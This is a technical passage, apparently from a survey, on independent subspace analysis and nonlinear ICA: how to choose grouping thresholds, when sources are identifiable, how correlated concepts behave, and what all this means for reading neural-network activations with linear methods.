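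Whitening has already removed correlations between components, so the grouping step needs another measure of dependence. Szabó and Lőrincz (2007), in *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’*, apply the functions cos(u) and cos(2u) to every component and add up the absolute correlations between the results. They connect two components if this score exceeds a threshold ε, and connected components go into the same group. In their tests, the sources had the shapes of letters, cartoon faces and three-dimensional solids, and with 20,000 samples the average error was at most 0.75% on a scale from 0 to 100%. They concluded that the known sufficient conditions could probably be widened considerably.

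Pairwise dependence scores can miss a group of dependent variables entirely. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let s₃ = s₁s₂. Any two of the three are independent, so every pairwise score is zero, yet any two determine the third. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* notes that such cases exist for ISA, although pairwise methods seem to work well in many applications.

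### Block-diagonalising the cumulants

The other route uses fourth-order cumulants. For whitened data z, these are

κᵢⱼₖₗ = E[zᵢzⱼzₖzₗ] − δᵢⱼδₖₗ − δᵢₖδⱼₗ − δᵢₗδⱼₖ

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. If all four indices are equal, this is the excess kurtosis. If we fix i and j and let k and l vary, we get a matrix, and there is one such matrix for each choice of i and j. In the sources' own coordinates, the cumulant is zero whenever k and l belong to different groups, so all the matrices are block diagonal with the same blocks. In the observed coordinates a rotation hides the blocks. The task is to find one rotation that restores them in every matrix at once.

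Theis does this with SJADE, an extension of the standard ICA algorithm JADE. Like JADE, SJADE looks for the rotation that makes the matrices as nearly diagonal as possible. Dependence within a group leaves some nonzero entries off the diagonal, and SJADE then reorders the coordinates to gather these entries into blocks. Theis proves that a rotation with the right blocks, and with the best choice of axes inside each block, is a local minimum of the function that JADE minimises. That function may have other minima, and Cai and Li (2020), in *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization*, still describe the conjecture behind this shortcut as only partially proved.

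In the largest test, Theis generated 100 matrices of size 40 × 40 with ten blocks, of sizes 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6. He hid the blocks with a random rotation and added noise with about a third of the signal's power. Theis did not give the algorithm the block sizes, and it recovered all of them. This is good evidence for the block-finding step, but not for the whole method, because Theis generated the matrices directly instead of estimating them from samples. In the ten-dimensional test from the previous section, which did use samples, SJADE split one plane into two lines.

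### What counts as one subspace

For exact matrices, the rule for choosing block sizes is to use as many blocks as possible while keeping every entry outside them at zero. Noise makes every entry nonzero, so without a threshold the rule always returns a single block containing everything.

Suppose ICA has returned four components. The dependence score is 0.30 for components 1 and 2, 0.12 for 3 and 4, 0.05 for 2 and 3, and below 0.02 for the other pairs. If we put components in the same group whenever a chain of scores above the threshold joins them, we get:

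| Threshold | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | {1, 2}, {3}, {4} |
| 0.08 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} |
| 0.03 | {1, 2, 3, 4} |

Whether the score of 0.05 is noise depends on the sample size. Chance correlations between independent variables are typically about 1/√n for n samples, which is 0.05 for 400 samples and 0.005 for 40,000. With 40,000 samples, we would have to accept that components 2 and 3 really are dependent, and exact ISA would then put all four components in one group. To keep two planes, we would have to choose a threshold that allows some real dependence between subspaces, and more data can't determine how much to allow. Searches for subspaces in language models, such as neighbour distance minimisation, involve a similar choice.

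In the tests by Szabó and Lőrincz, a range of thresholds gave the best result. The largest was two to five times the smallest, depending on the data, and the range widened as the sample grew. They found these thresholds by comparing each result with the true mixing matrix, which nobody has for a trained network.

Cai and Li prove how much noise their block-diagonalisation method can handle. The method finds the correct block sizes if the noise is small enough relative to both how far every block is from splitting further and how far the problem is from having a second, different solution. This requirement becomes stricter as the number of blocks and dimensions grows. But both distances come from the noise-free matrices, so an analyst can't compute them exactly from real data, and the method needs its own tolerance.

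Sometimes no threshold works, because the measure of dependence suits the data poorly. In *Independent Subspace Analysis Using Three Scatter Matrices*, Nordhausen and Oja (2011) mixed a single source with two planes of points shaped like the Greek letters μ and Λ, and drew 1,000 samples. After an ICA step based on covariances and fourth moments, they tried two measures for grouping the five components. With rank correlations, the highest-scoring pair, at 0.16, contained components from different planes. With correlations based on whether each value lay in the top quarter of its component, the two correct pairs scored 0.27 and 0.20, and no other pair scored above 0.12. Both measures worked after a different ICA step. Nordhausen and Oja doubt that any one combination is best for all data, and advise trying several.

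### Searches that stop in the wrong place

Even with a good contrast function, a search can end in a local minimum, a solution that is worse than the best one but that no small change improves. In *FastISA*, Hyvärinen and Köster generated 50,000 samples with 40 dimensions divided into ten groups of four, and gave their algorithm the group size. From random starting points, it always ended in a local minimum. When they started it from the correct solution with some noise added, it reached the best solution in only 6 of 15 trials.

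The algorithm usually converged within 5 to 15 steps, so fast convergence doesn't indicate a correct answer. Hyvärinen and Köster suspect that the local minima are due more to the model than to their algorithm, because an earlier ISA method had also run into them. The groups in this test were spherical, so they meet the condition of the separation theorem, but that theorem concerns the global minimum of the ICA cost function and doesn't guarantee that a search will reach it.

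### Structure in noise

An algorithm that looks for non-Gaussian directions can find them in data that has none. If there are no more samples than dimensions, we can usually find a direction in which one sample stands out and all the others share a single value. With 1,000 samples, the excess kurtosis along that direction is about 995, far higher than for most real sources. *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) shows that ICA produces such spikes when samples are too few or too noisy.

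The problem persists when the samples outnumber the dimensions by a fixed factor, but disappears as the ratio of samples to dimensions grows without limit. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, study pure Gaussian noise in the fixed-ratio setting and determine which distributions a broad class of efficient algorithms can produce by choosing a direction after seeing the data. They treat a projection as a sign of real structure only if its distribution is outside that set.

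Finding real structure may also take more data than people expect. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, hid one non-Gaussian direction among d − 1 Gaussian ones. They prove that FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs on the order of d⁴ samples to find it from a random start, whereas the best efficient methods need about d². Ignoring constant factors, that is about 350 billion samples against 590,000 for the 768 dimensions of BERT-base. With d² samples, FastICA's estimate was no closer to the hidden direction than a random guess. But d² samples were enough on patches of natural images, which are far less Gaussian than this test case, so FastICA may not need d⁴ samples on activations either.

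### Three ICA algorithms on data that do not fit ICA

So far the data have had the structure the method assumed, or no structure at all. Theis also tested what happens when the assumption is wrong. He mixed a two-dimensional irreducible group with a separate one-dimensional source, which gave three observed variables. Over 100 runs, he applied the ICA algorithms FastICA, JADE and Extended Infomax to such data. All three algorithms assume three independent one-dimensional sources, which these data don't have.

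None of the algorithms recovered the mixing matrix in any run. JADE and Extended Infomax still found the correct plane and line once Theis had put their components in the right order, but FastICA did not.

Two of the mixing matrix's three columns are axes within the plane, and independence doesn't determine those axes, so the algorithms were not at fault for failing to recover the matrix. JADE and Extended Infomax found everything that independence determines, but comparing only the matrices would have counted them as failures. FastICA made a real error because it got the plane wrong, and the plane is unique.

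JADE uses the same diagonalisation as SJADE, and the right blocks are a local minimum of its objective function, which explains JADE's success. FastICA's failure is harder to generalise, because Szabó and Lőrincz used FastICA for the first step of their own tests and found the right subspaces.

Theis warned, based on the experiment, that an ICA algorithm returns components whether or not independent ones exist. If none exist, the components are only "as independent as possible", and they depend on the contrast function and the algorithm, so they are not unique. The warning also applies to versions of ISA that fix the group size in advance. General ISA avoids the problem in theory, but if everything depends slightly on everything else, it returns the whole space as one group. To get smaller groups, we have to accept some dependence between them, and then the uniqueness theorem no longer applies.

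### Four kinds of artifact

In *Icasso*, Himberg and Hyvärinen give three reasons why an ICA result may be unreliable: the data don't follow the model, the search stops at a local optimum, or the sample is too small. An ISA result can also be unreliable because the assumed block sizes are wrong.

| Artifact | What goes wrong | Does more data help? | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | The assumed sources don't exist, and several splits may fit about equally well | No | Change the contrast function |
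| Wrong block sizes | The threshold splits a true group or merges two | Often, if the true groups are exactly independent | Vary the threshold |
| Local minimum | The search stops at a poor solution | Not reliably | Restart from many random points |
| Finite sample | The algorithm fits chance patterns | Yes | Resample the data, or run the method on Gaussian noise of the same size |

Resampling here usually means the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed. In *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections*, Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues rerun ICA on each bootstrap sample and measure how much the solution rotates in the plane of each pair of components. This suits subspaces well because it can show that a plane is stable even when the axes within it are not. In that case, the angle varies a lot within the pair but hardly at all between that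 pair and the other components.

Himberg and Hyvärinen combined restarts with a bootstrap on magnetic recordings of brain activity. Signals from eye movements and the heartbeat, which earlier studies had identified, were among the most stable components. The fourth most stable component also appeared in repeated experiments, but Himberg and Hyvärinen had no physiological explanation for it.

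## What is lost when the mixing is nonlinear?

The uniqueness theorems for ICA and ISA assume that the mixing is linear, x = As. Real data rarely arise that way. The pixels of a photograph depend on the position of the lamp through shadows and reflections, which no matrix can describe. The obvious generalisation is

x = f(s)

where the sources s are still independent and f is any smooth function with a smooth inverse. With this one change, independence stops determining anything useful. There are infinitely many ways to turn the data into independent components, and most of them mix the true sources.

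### Two ways to make false sources

Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved this in 1999, building on a construction that Darmois had published in the early 1950s. For two observed variables x₁ and x₂ it has two steps:

1. Replace x₁ by its percentile, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁).
2. Replace x₂ by its percentile among only those data points that have the same x₁, y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

The percentiles of a continuous variable are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In step 2 this is true separately for each value of x₁, so knowing x₁ gives no information about y₂. Therefore y₁ and y₂ are independent, and no information is lost because we can recover x₁ and x₂ from them.

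As an example, let s₁ and s₂ be independent waiting times, each with density e^(−s), and let x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. This mixing is linear and neither source is Gaussian, so linear ICA would recover both. Write T for the sum s₁ + s₂. Given T, the second waiting time is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and T, so y₂ = s₂/T. If we then stretch each percentile y into −ln(1 − y), which turns an even spread into a waiting time, we get

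z₁ = T − ln(1 + T),  z₂ = ln(T/s₁)

z₁ and z₂ are independent and have exactly the same joint distribution as s₁ and s₂, but each depends on both sources. If s₂ stays at 1 while s₁ rises from 1 to 2, z₁ rises from 0.90 to 1.61 and z₂ falls from 0.69 to 0.41. We lost the sources because we allowed a nonlinear solution, not because of a problem with the data.

Starting from x₁ was arbitrary. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) points out that we could first transform the data and start from any function of x₁ and x₂, so any such function could pass for an independent component. With more variables, we repeat step 2, conditioning each new variable on all the earlier ones, as *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes.

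The construction works even when the sources are not independent, as Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) note in a remark in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*. This is a problem for ISA because irreducibility only rules out splitting a group by a *linear* map. If nonlinear maps are allowed, any random vector with a smooth density can be split into single independent coordinates, so no irreducible groups of several dimensions remain. A nonlinear ISA therefore needs another criterion for grouping coordinates.

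A second argument is simpler and starts from the true sources:

1. Convert each source to a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles.
2. Rotate the result, which is a round Gaussian cloud, by any angle.
3. Convert each coordinate back to the original distribution by matching percentiles again.

For two sources spread evenly between 0 and 1, step 1 takes the point (0.50, 0.84) to (0, 1), a 45-degree rotation takes it to (−0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives (0.24, 0.76). The resulting points have the same distribution as the original sources, so their coordinates are still independent. Linear ICA's requirement that sources be non-Gaussian does not help here, because step 1 makes every source Gaussian.

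False solutions can also be wrong in only part of the space. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) describes an example in which the sources fill a square evenly. The example rotates each point in a disc inside the square around the disc's centre, by an angle that shrinks to zero at the rim. The points still fill the square evenly, but the sources are now mixed inside the disc and correct outside it. We can add as many discs as we like, so the number of free parameters has no limit, whereas in linear ICA with Gaussian sources it is d(d−1)/2.

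### What this meant for disentanglement

Machine learning researchers encountered this problem in work on disentanglement, which tries to learn a representation where each coordinate follows one factor of the data, such as an object's colour or position. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any independent sources with a density, in two or more dimensions, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the distribution and make every new coordinate depend on every old one. Two models that differ by such a map produce the same data, so a method that uses only the data can't tell them apart. If its representation is disentangled for one model, it is entangled for the other.

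Locatello et al. (2019) concluded that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the method and the data. They acknowledge that real data may well have structure that the right assumptions could exploit. To test whether the methods of the time had found such assumptions, they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets, using 50 seeds for each setting. The seed and the strength of the regularisation seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but they found no way to identify those models without labels for the true factors.

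### Other conditions can expose a false solution

One repair is to observe something else along with x. Call it u: the time of a measurement, a class label, or the sound that goes with an image. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assume that the sources are independent once we know u, which in terms of densities is

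log p(s | u) = q₁(s₁, u) + … + qₙ(sₙ, u)

The waiting-time example shows why u helps. Under a second condition, s₁ might be half as long on average, with density 2e^(−2s₁), while s₂ keeps the same distribution. The false solution was built from T and s₂/T, which are no longer independent under this condition, because their joint density is proportional to T·e^(−T(2 − s₂/T)) and does not factor into a function of T times a function of s₂/T. This rules out the false solution, since a solution must give independent components under every condition.

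We can even read off the true source. Let g be the inverse of f, and J its matrix of partial derivatives. The density of the data under condition u is

log p(x | u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(gᵢ(x), u) + log |det J(x)|

The last term contains the unknown stretching by f and is the same under both conditions, so it cancels when we subtract the first log density from the second, leaving ln 2 − s₁. We can in principle estimate both densities from data, so their ratio gives s₁ at every point, however nonlinear f is.

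The change has to be of the right kind. If both waiting times became half as long, T and s₂/T would still be independent and the false solution would survive. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner exclude such cases with a condition they call variability. Collect the first and second derivatives of the log-densities in one vector:

w(y, u) = (∂q₁/∂y₁, …, ∂qₙ/∂yₙ, ∂²q₁/∂y₁², …, ∂²qₙ/∂yₙ²)

For every y, there must be 2n + 1 values of u, u₀ to u₂ₙ, for which the 2n differences w(y, uⱼ) − w(y, u₀) are linearly independent. Roughly, u must affect the sources strongly and in many different ways. The sources are then identifiable up to order and an invertible function of each one. The ambiguity about these functions can't be removed, because if s₁ and s₂ are independent, so are s₁³ and s₂.

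Some simple families of sources fail the variability condition but are still nearly identifiable. The waiting times are an example, because their log-densities are straight lines, whose second derivatives are zero. For families like this, where u affects each source through a single parameter, n + 1 suitable values of u determine one function of each source, up to a linear map that mixes these functions. Linear ICA can often remove the linear map. The function may still lose information about the source. For example, if u changes only the variance of a Gaussian source, we recover the square of the source but not its sign.

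Dependence over time can also make the sources identifiable, without labels. If the sources are independent time series, then s₁ now is independent of s₂ at every earlier moment too, which gives many more constraints than independence at a single moment. If each source depends on its own past strongly enough, and in a sufficiently non-Gaussian way, it is identifiable up to a monotonic function.

Applying the theorem to a network's activations requires a u that comes from outside the data. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner warn that a u which is a function of x can break the independence that the theorem requires. A label obtained by clustering the activations is one example of such a u.

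### Restricting the mixing function

The alternative is to keep plain independence and allow fewer functions f. Most proposals restrict the Jacobian of f, the matrix whose column i is the direction in which x moves when source i changes slightly. That direction is the feature direction when the mixing is linear, but it can vary from point to point when the mixing is nonlinear.

The strictest proposal requires the columns to be perpendicular and of length one everywhere, so that f preserves distances locally. If x has as many dimensions as s, this is too restrictive, because the only such functions are a fixed rotation plus a shift, which reduces the problem to linear ICA. If x has more dimensions than s, f can be nonlinear. For example, rolling a sheet of paper into a tube changes no distances along the sheet. Buchholz and colleagues cite an earlier proof that maps of this sort are identifiable.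 They also cite results from mechanics showing that a map that is *nearly* a rotation at every point is close to a single rotation overall. This matters for applications, where exact isometry is unrealistic, but they leave its use in ICA to future work.

Conformal maps preserve angles but may stretch distances. At each point, the columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular and equal in length, but that length can vary between points. Buchholz and colleagues prove that in three or more dimensions, conformal maps are identifiable up to order, sign, a shift and one common scale if at most one source is Gaussian and the densities are reasonably smooth. In two dimensions, they need slightly different conditions on the sources. According to *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), the 1999 result covered only two sources and left a rotation undetermined.

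Independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues proposed, asks only for perpendicular columns, whose lengths may differ. The motivation is that nature doesn't tune the effect of one source to that of another, much as speakers at a party don't choose their places to suit the microphones. They measure violations by

c(s) = Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − log |det J_f(s)|

which is zero exactly when the columns are perpendicular. Under mild conditions, false solutions built from conditional percentiles always have a positive average c. Those built by rotating Gaussians do too, if the true mixing is conformal and apart from a few special rotations. In an experiment with 1,000 random two-dimensional mixings, the learned false solutions all scored clearly above zero.

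I find the assumption harder to accept than the theorems. Even the linear mixing of the waiting times violates it, because the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, which gives c = ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35. Gresele and colleagues argue that independently chosen directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. They also tested mixings made from random neural networks, which do not satisfy the assumption. The true mixing's score grew with the number of layers but usually stayed below the false solution's.

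Buchholz and colleagues found false solutions beyond these two kinds, based on polar coordinates, for data whose distribution is the same in every direction. They also proved that gradual changes in the interior of the source space cannot turn the true mixing into a false one if the columns of its Jacobian stay perpendicular throughout. This result does not extend to volume-preserving maps, which allow infinitely many false solutions even when the distribution of the sources is known.

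| Assumption | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Independent given u, with the variability condition | Order, and an invertible function of each source |
| Independent given u, one parameter per source | A linear map of one function of each source |
| Independent time series with strong enough time dependence | Order, and a monotonic function of each source |
| f preserves distances | Order, sign and shift |
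| f is conformal | Order, sign, shift and a common scale |
| Jacobian columns are perpendicular | At least order and an invertible function of each source; possibly more |
| f preserves volume | Infinitely many nonlinear mixtures |

(The rows on distances and conformal maps also need the usual limit of one Gaussian source.)

### Blocks instead of single sources

If a concept has several dimensions, we may be content to recover its block of coordinates as a whole. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, show how to do this with pairs. Each pair consists of two views of the same thing, such as a photograph and a recoloured copy. The sources fall into content c, which is the same in both views, and style s, which may change. A learned representation ĉ block-identifies the content if

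ĉ = h(c)

for some invertible function h, so that ĉ contains everything about the content and nothing else about the style.

To find such a ĉ, we can train an invertible network g and make its first few outputs, as many as there are content dimensions, agree between the two views:

minimise E ‖g(x)_content − g(x̃)_content‖²

The true inverse of f achieves zero loss, so every minimiser must too. If a minimiser's content outputs depended on style anywhere, the loss would be above zero, because each style variable has a positive chance of changing there and making the outputs of the two views differ. The outputs therefore depend on content alone, and they keep all of it because g is invertible. If g isn't invertible, a term that rewards spread-out outputs also preserves all the content. The argument doesn't require independence, so content variables may depend on each other and style may depend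 on content.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, the learned block predicted the content with an R² of at least 0.98. It predicted the style with an R² of 0.07 when all the variables were independent and 0.80 when content influenced style. The higher value is consistent with the theorem, because in that case the content helps predict the style.

Which features count as content depends on how the pairs are made, even when the images are of the same kind. With rendered images of objects, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that pairs made by cropping led to a representation that captured the background's hue perfectly (R² = 1.00) but the object's class poorly (0.28). When they combined small crops with colour distortion, the class score was 1.00 and the hue score 0.02.

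Nonlinear ISA uses an auxiliary variable u instead of pairs. Setlur, Poczos and Black (2020), in *Nonlinear ISA with Auxiliary Variables for Learning Speech Representations*, assume n sources of d dimensions each, such as speaker characteristics and speech sounds, that are independent given u. They train a network to distinguish real pairs of x and u from shuffled ones, with a separate term for each block. They sketch a proof that each learned block is an invertible function of one source, under a version of the variability condition that requires 2·n·d + 1 suitable values of u, or 1,537 for twelve blocks of 64 dimensions. They also fix the block size in advance, whereas in linear ISA the distribution determines it.

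### An invertible map is much more freedom than a rotation

In linear ISA on whitened data, two solutions could differ inside a block only by a rotation, but here they can differ by any invertible function. If ĉ agrees between the views of every pair, then so does φ(ĉ) for every invertible φ, and both score equally well on the training objective. Rewarding spread-out outputs restricts φ to functions that preserve an even distribution, but these still include all the Gaussian rotations and the twisted discs.

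For example, one block might hold a vehicle's velocity as a two-dimensional vector, with heading as its direction and speed as its length. One allowed φ rotates each vector clockwise by 90 degrees for every metre per second of speed. The vector for a vehicle driving north then points east at 1 m/s and south at 2 m/s. The block still contains the exact heading, but no direction in it represents north. Distances are also lost, including the whitened distances that were the same for every solution in linear ISA.

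Some properties survive nonlinear mixing. Two inputs have the same ĉ exactly when they have the same content, and a closed loop of headings remains a closed loop, because a continuous invertible map can't break it. If all the blocks are identified, replacing one block's values with those from another input has the same effect in every solution. Setting a block to zero does not, because zero may represent different velocities in different solutions.

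In one nonlinear model the freedom shrinks back to a linear map. In a post-nonlinear mixture, a linear mixing y = As comes first, and an unknown invertible function then distorts each coordinate of y separately. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *Provable Subspace Identification Under Post-Nonlinear Mixtures*, rely on redundancy, that is, on having more observed coordinates than sources. Take two sources and three coordinates with y₃ = y₁ + y₂. We look for a correction to each coordinate that restores this relation. If hᵢ is the combined effect of distortion and correction on coordinate i, we need

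h₃(y₁ + y₂) = h₁(y₁) + h₂(y₂)

Differentiating with respect to y₁ and then y₂ gives h₃″ = 0, so h₃ is affine, and therefore h₁ and h₂ are too. This recovers the sources up to an invertible linear map without assuming that they are independent. The argument does require a nontrivial relation among several coordinates. If y₃ were only a copy of y₁, we could not detect a distortion common to both.

### When can we read a trained network with linear methods?

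PCA, ICA and ISA are all methods for finding linear structure in activations. If sources s generate the data x = f(s) and the network computes a representation r(x), the activation is r(f(s)). The linear theorems apply if r undoes the nonlinearity of f, making the activation a linear function of the sources.

For subspaces, a little less is enough. Suppose the activation has the form

A₁h₁(s₁) + A₂h₂(s₂) + … + Aₖhₖ(sₖ)

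where each hᵢ may be nonlinear but involves only one source. The hᵢ(sᵢ) are independent if the sᵢ are, so we can treat them as the sources, and ISA applies as before. Curvature within a concept is harmless. Interaction between concepts is not. If a network represents velocity as a vector, and heading and speed are independent, linear ISA will in general return a single irreducible plane, although it contains two independent concepts.

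There is some theoretical reason to expect the last layer of a classifier to be linear in this sense. A classifier usually computes the probability of label u from its last layer h(x) as

p(u | x) ∝ exp(h(x)·v(u) + b(u))

By Bayes' rule, the difference between log p(x | u) and log p(x | u₀) is then a linear function of h(x). If the sources are independent given the label and have one parameter each, it is also a weighted sum of one function of each source. With enough labels we can solve for those functions, which must therefore be linear in h(x). Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner prove a result of this kind for their training method. A language model's last layer has the same form, with the next token as the label, so the argument would apply if concepts were independent given the next token, which seems like a strong assumption. The argument also gives no guarantee for the middle layers, where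 much interpretability work is done. Most of these theorems also assume an invertible mixing with as many observed variables as sources. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) points out this limitation, and superposition violates the assumption.

So it is largely an empirical question, and there are a few ways to test it. The most direct is to vary two concepts separately and check for interaction. With a for the activation, the additive form implies

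a(north, fast) − a(north, slow) − a(east, fast) + a(east, slow) = 0

A velocity vector fails this test, because going faster moves the activation north when the heading is north and east when the heading is east. We would have to treat heading and speed as one block. The test needs inputs in which we control both concepts, so it can't rule out interactions with concepts nobody has thought of.

Comparing a linear and a nonlinear predictor of the same concept is easier but less conclusive. In the simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, linear regression recovered the content almost as well as a nonlinear method (R² of 0.98 against 0.99), although the theorem would have allowed a badly distorted block. This is encouraging, but the mixing was a small random network. A good linear predictor also shows only that some direction tracks the concept, and the rest of the activation could still contain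 interactions. A poor linear predictor may not mean much either. For example, a heading's sine and cosine determine its value in degrees, but that value is not a linear function of them.

A flexible nonlinear method can always find independent components, so we learn nothing about the data by finding them. A linear map can't split most distributions into independent parts, so if ISA finds subspaces that are very nearly independent on fresh data, that is evidence for the linear model. The exception is when the activations are close to Gaussian, because then removing the correlations is enough to make the subspaces nearly independent.

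## What if the concepts depend on one another?

Few concepts are independent. Medical texts tend to be formal, every text about dogs is also about animals, and a date can't fall on both a Monday and a Tuesday. Correlation, nesting and mutual exclusion all violate the assumptions of ICA, but their effects differ. Sometimes ICA still returns a unique answer, but it isn't the direction of any concept. In other cases, the concepts merge into one subspace that no linear method based on independence can split.

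### A unique answer that is not the concept's direction

Suppose a network represents two concepts with strengths c₁ and c₂ along directions u₁ and u₂:

h = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂

Concept 2 partly follows concept 1, so that c₂ = 0.6c₁ + n, where n is non-Gaussian noise independent of c₁. If c₁ has variance 1 and n has variance 0.64, then c₂ also has variance 1, and the correlation between the concepts is 0.6. Substituting for c₂ gives

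h = c₁(u₁ + 0.6u₂) + n·u₂

This is a linear mixture of two independent sources, c₁ and n, and at most one of them is Gaussian. By Comon's theorem, ICA must return these two sources, with the directions u₁ + 0.6u₂ and u₂. If u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular and equally long, the direction for concept 1 is 31 degrees away from u₁. Every successful run will find this same direction, and more data will only make the estimate of it more precise.

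For concept 1, ICA finds the correct strength but the wrong direction. For concept 2, it finds the correct direction, but the coefficient it returns is n, which has a correlation of 0.8 with c₂ and omits the 36% of c₂'s variance that comes from concept 1. Reading concept 1 from an activation therefore gives exactly c₁, but adding the returned direction to an activation to strengthen concept 1 also raises concept 2 by 0.6 for every unit added.

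A better algorithm can't fix this, because a network that represents concept 1 along u₁ + 0.6u₂, and is given texts in which the two concepts are independent, would produce exactly the same cloud of activations. We need information beyond the activations to tell the two networks apart.

The loss of information about concept 2 is an example of a general problem. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) explains that if we force two parts of a representation to be independent when their sources are correlated, at least one part can't contain everything about its source. Relatedly, models that learn a representation by fitting the data are biased toward mixing correlated factors. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (Träuble et al., 2020) illustrates this with foot size and body height. A model with independent coordinates that separated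 the two would also generate tall people with tiny feet. Such people are missing from the data, so the model would fit worse than one that mixed the two factors.

### When concepts merge into one subspace

The same correlation of 0.6 can also come from a common cause t:

c₁ = √0.6·t + √0.4·n₁,  c₂ = √0.6·t + √0.4·n₂

Here t, n₁ and n₂ are independent and non-Gaussian. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two weighted sums of c₁ and c₂ can be independent only if they share none of these variables. To avoid sharing n₁ or n₂, one sum must be a multiple of c₁ and the other a multiple of c₂, but then both contain t. So no linear map makes the coordinates independent. ISA correctly returns the whole plane as one irreducible group, but independence does not determine any directions within it.

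Nested concepts also merge into an irreducible plane. If "dog" implies "animal", there are three possible combinations, because a text can have neither concept, only "animal", or both. Two independent coordinates that each take at least two values have at least four combinations, and an invertible map can't turn three points into four. Mutually exclusive concepts such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" also have three combinations, so they form an irreducible plane for the same reason.

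This argument extends to larger families. A family of n mutually exclusive concepts has n + 1 combinations, counting "none of them". A group of dimension p needs at least p + 1 different values, or it would fit into fewer dimensions. Two independent groups of dimensions p and q, with p + q = n, therefore need at least

(p + 1)(q + 1) = n + 1 + pq

combinations, which is too many. The whole family is one irreducible group. So is a taxonomy in which each text has at most one most specific category, because its n categories also allow only n + 1 combinations. (Some searches for subspaces in language models look for mutually exclusive groups on purpose.)

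Two independent concepts also end up in the same group if each depends on a third in a way that no linear map can remove. In the extreme case, one random factor multiplies every concept, for instance because the network represents everything more strongly on some tokens. Then the only irreducible part is the entire activation space, and any finer split requires a tolerance for dependence between the parts, which the uniqueness theorem doesn't provide.

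ICA can leave some dependence between the components it finds in language data. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) applies ICA to 300-dimensional word embeddings. If two components Sᵢ and Sⱼ are independent and have unit variance, the average of Sᵢ²Sⱼ² is 1. The components ICA found were uncorrelated, but this average differed from 1 by varying amounts across pairs, so they were not exactly independent. Some coarser grouping of them could still be close to independent.

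### Asking less of the distribution

A shared random scale defeats ISA, but it need not hide the individual directions. The condition that Ribot and colleagues study, pairwise mean independence, requires only that

E(sᵢ | sⱼ) = E(sᵢ) for all i ≠ j

so one source may affect how widely another varies, but not its average. Sources that share a scale meet this condition if they are otherwise independent with mean zero. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, had already proved that some models with a common variance are identifiable.

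Non-Gaussian sources are no longer enough, however. To identify the directions from fourth-order cumulants, no two sources may have the same excess kurtosis after whitening. Third-order cumulants work if at most one source has a third cumulant of zero. Ribot and colleagues also prove that if we drop mean independence for even one ordered pair of sources, the cumulants of any one order generally fail to determine the mixing. Mean independence also implies zero correlation, so it can't help with the 0.6 example.

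Conditional independence allows the sources to be correlated, as long as an observed variable such as a label accounts for the correlation. As the previous section described, we can then recover each source up to an invertible function if the label affects the sources in enough different ways.

Another option is to consider only whether values can occur together, not how often they do. The support of a variable is the set of values it can take, and two concepts have independent supports if every value of one can occur with every value of the other. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) give the example of cows and camels: cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can also stand on sand.

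Suppose c₁ and c₂ both lie between 0 and 1, with all pairs possible but similar values more common. The possible pairs fill a square. An invertible linear map turns the square into a parallelogram, whose sides are parallel to the axes only if the map just reorders and rescales the coordinates. The directions are therefore identifiable however strong the correlation is, as long as all pairs in the square remain possible. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, prove the same for polynomial mixings, up to order, shift and scale.

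But this criterion can fail in the same way as ICA. If c₁ and n are bounded in the 0.6 example, the possible values of (c₁, c₂) fill a slanted parallelogram, while those of (c₁, n) fill a rectangle. Support independence then selects c₁ and n, just as ICA did. If c₁ and n can each take any value, the support is the whole plane and every pair of axes satisfies the criterion.

The independent-support criterion is most plausible when a common cause produces the correlation. In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2021) prove that concepts with no causal effect on each other have independent supports if the common cause changes only how likely their values are and never makes any value impossible. As an example of a violation, they treat a photo of a rabbit with the sea as background as impossible because rabbits can't swim. Nested and mutually exclusive concepts always violate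 the criterion. For general nonlinear maps, their uniqueness theorem needs several further conditions, which they added after other researchers found a counterexample to an earlier version.

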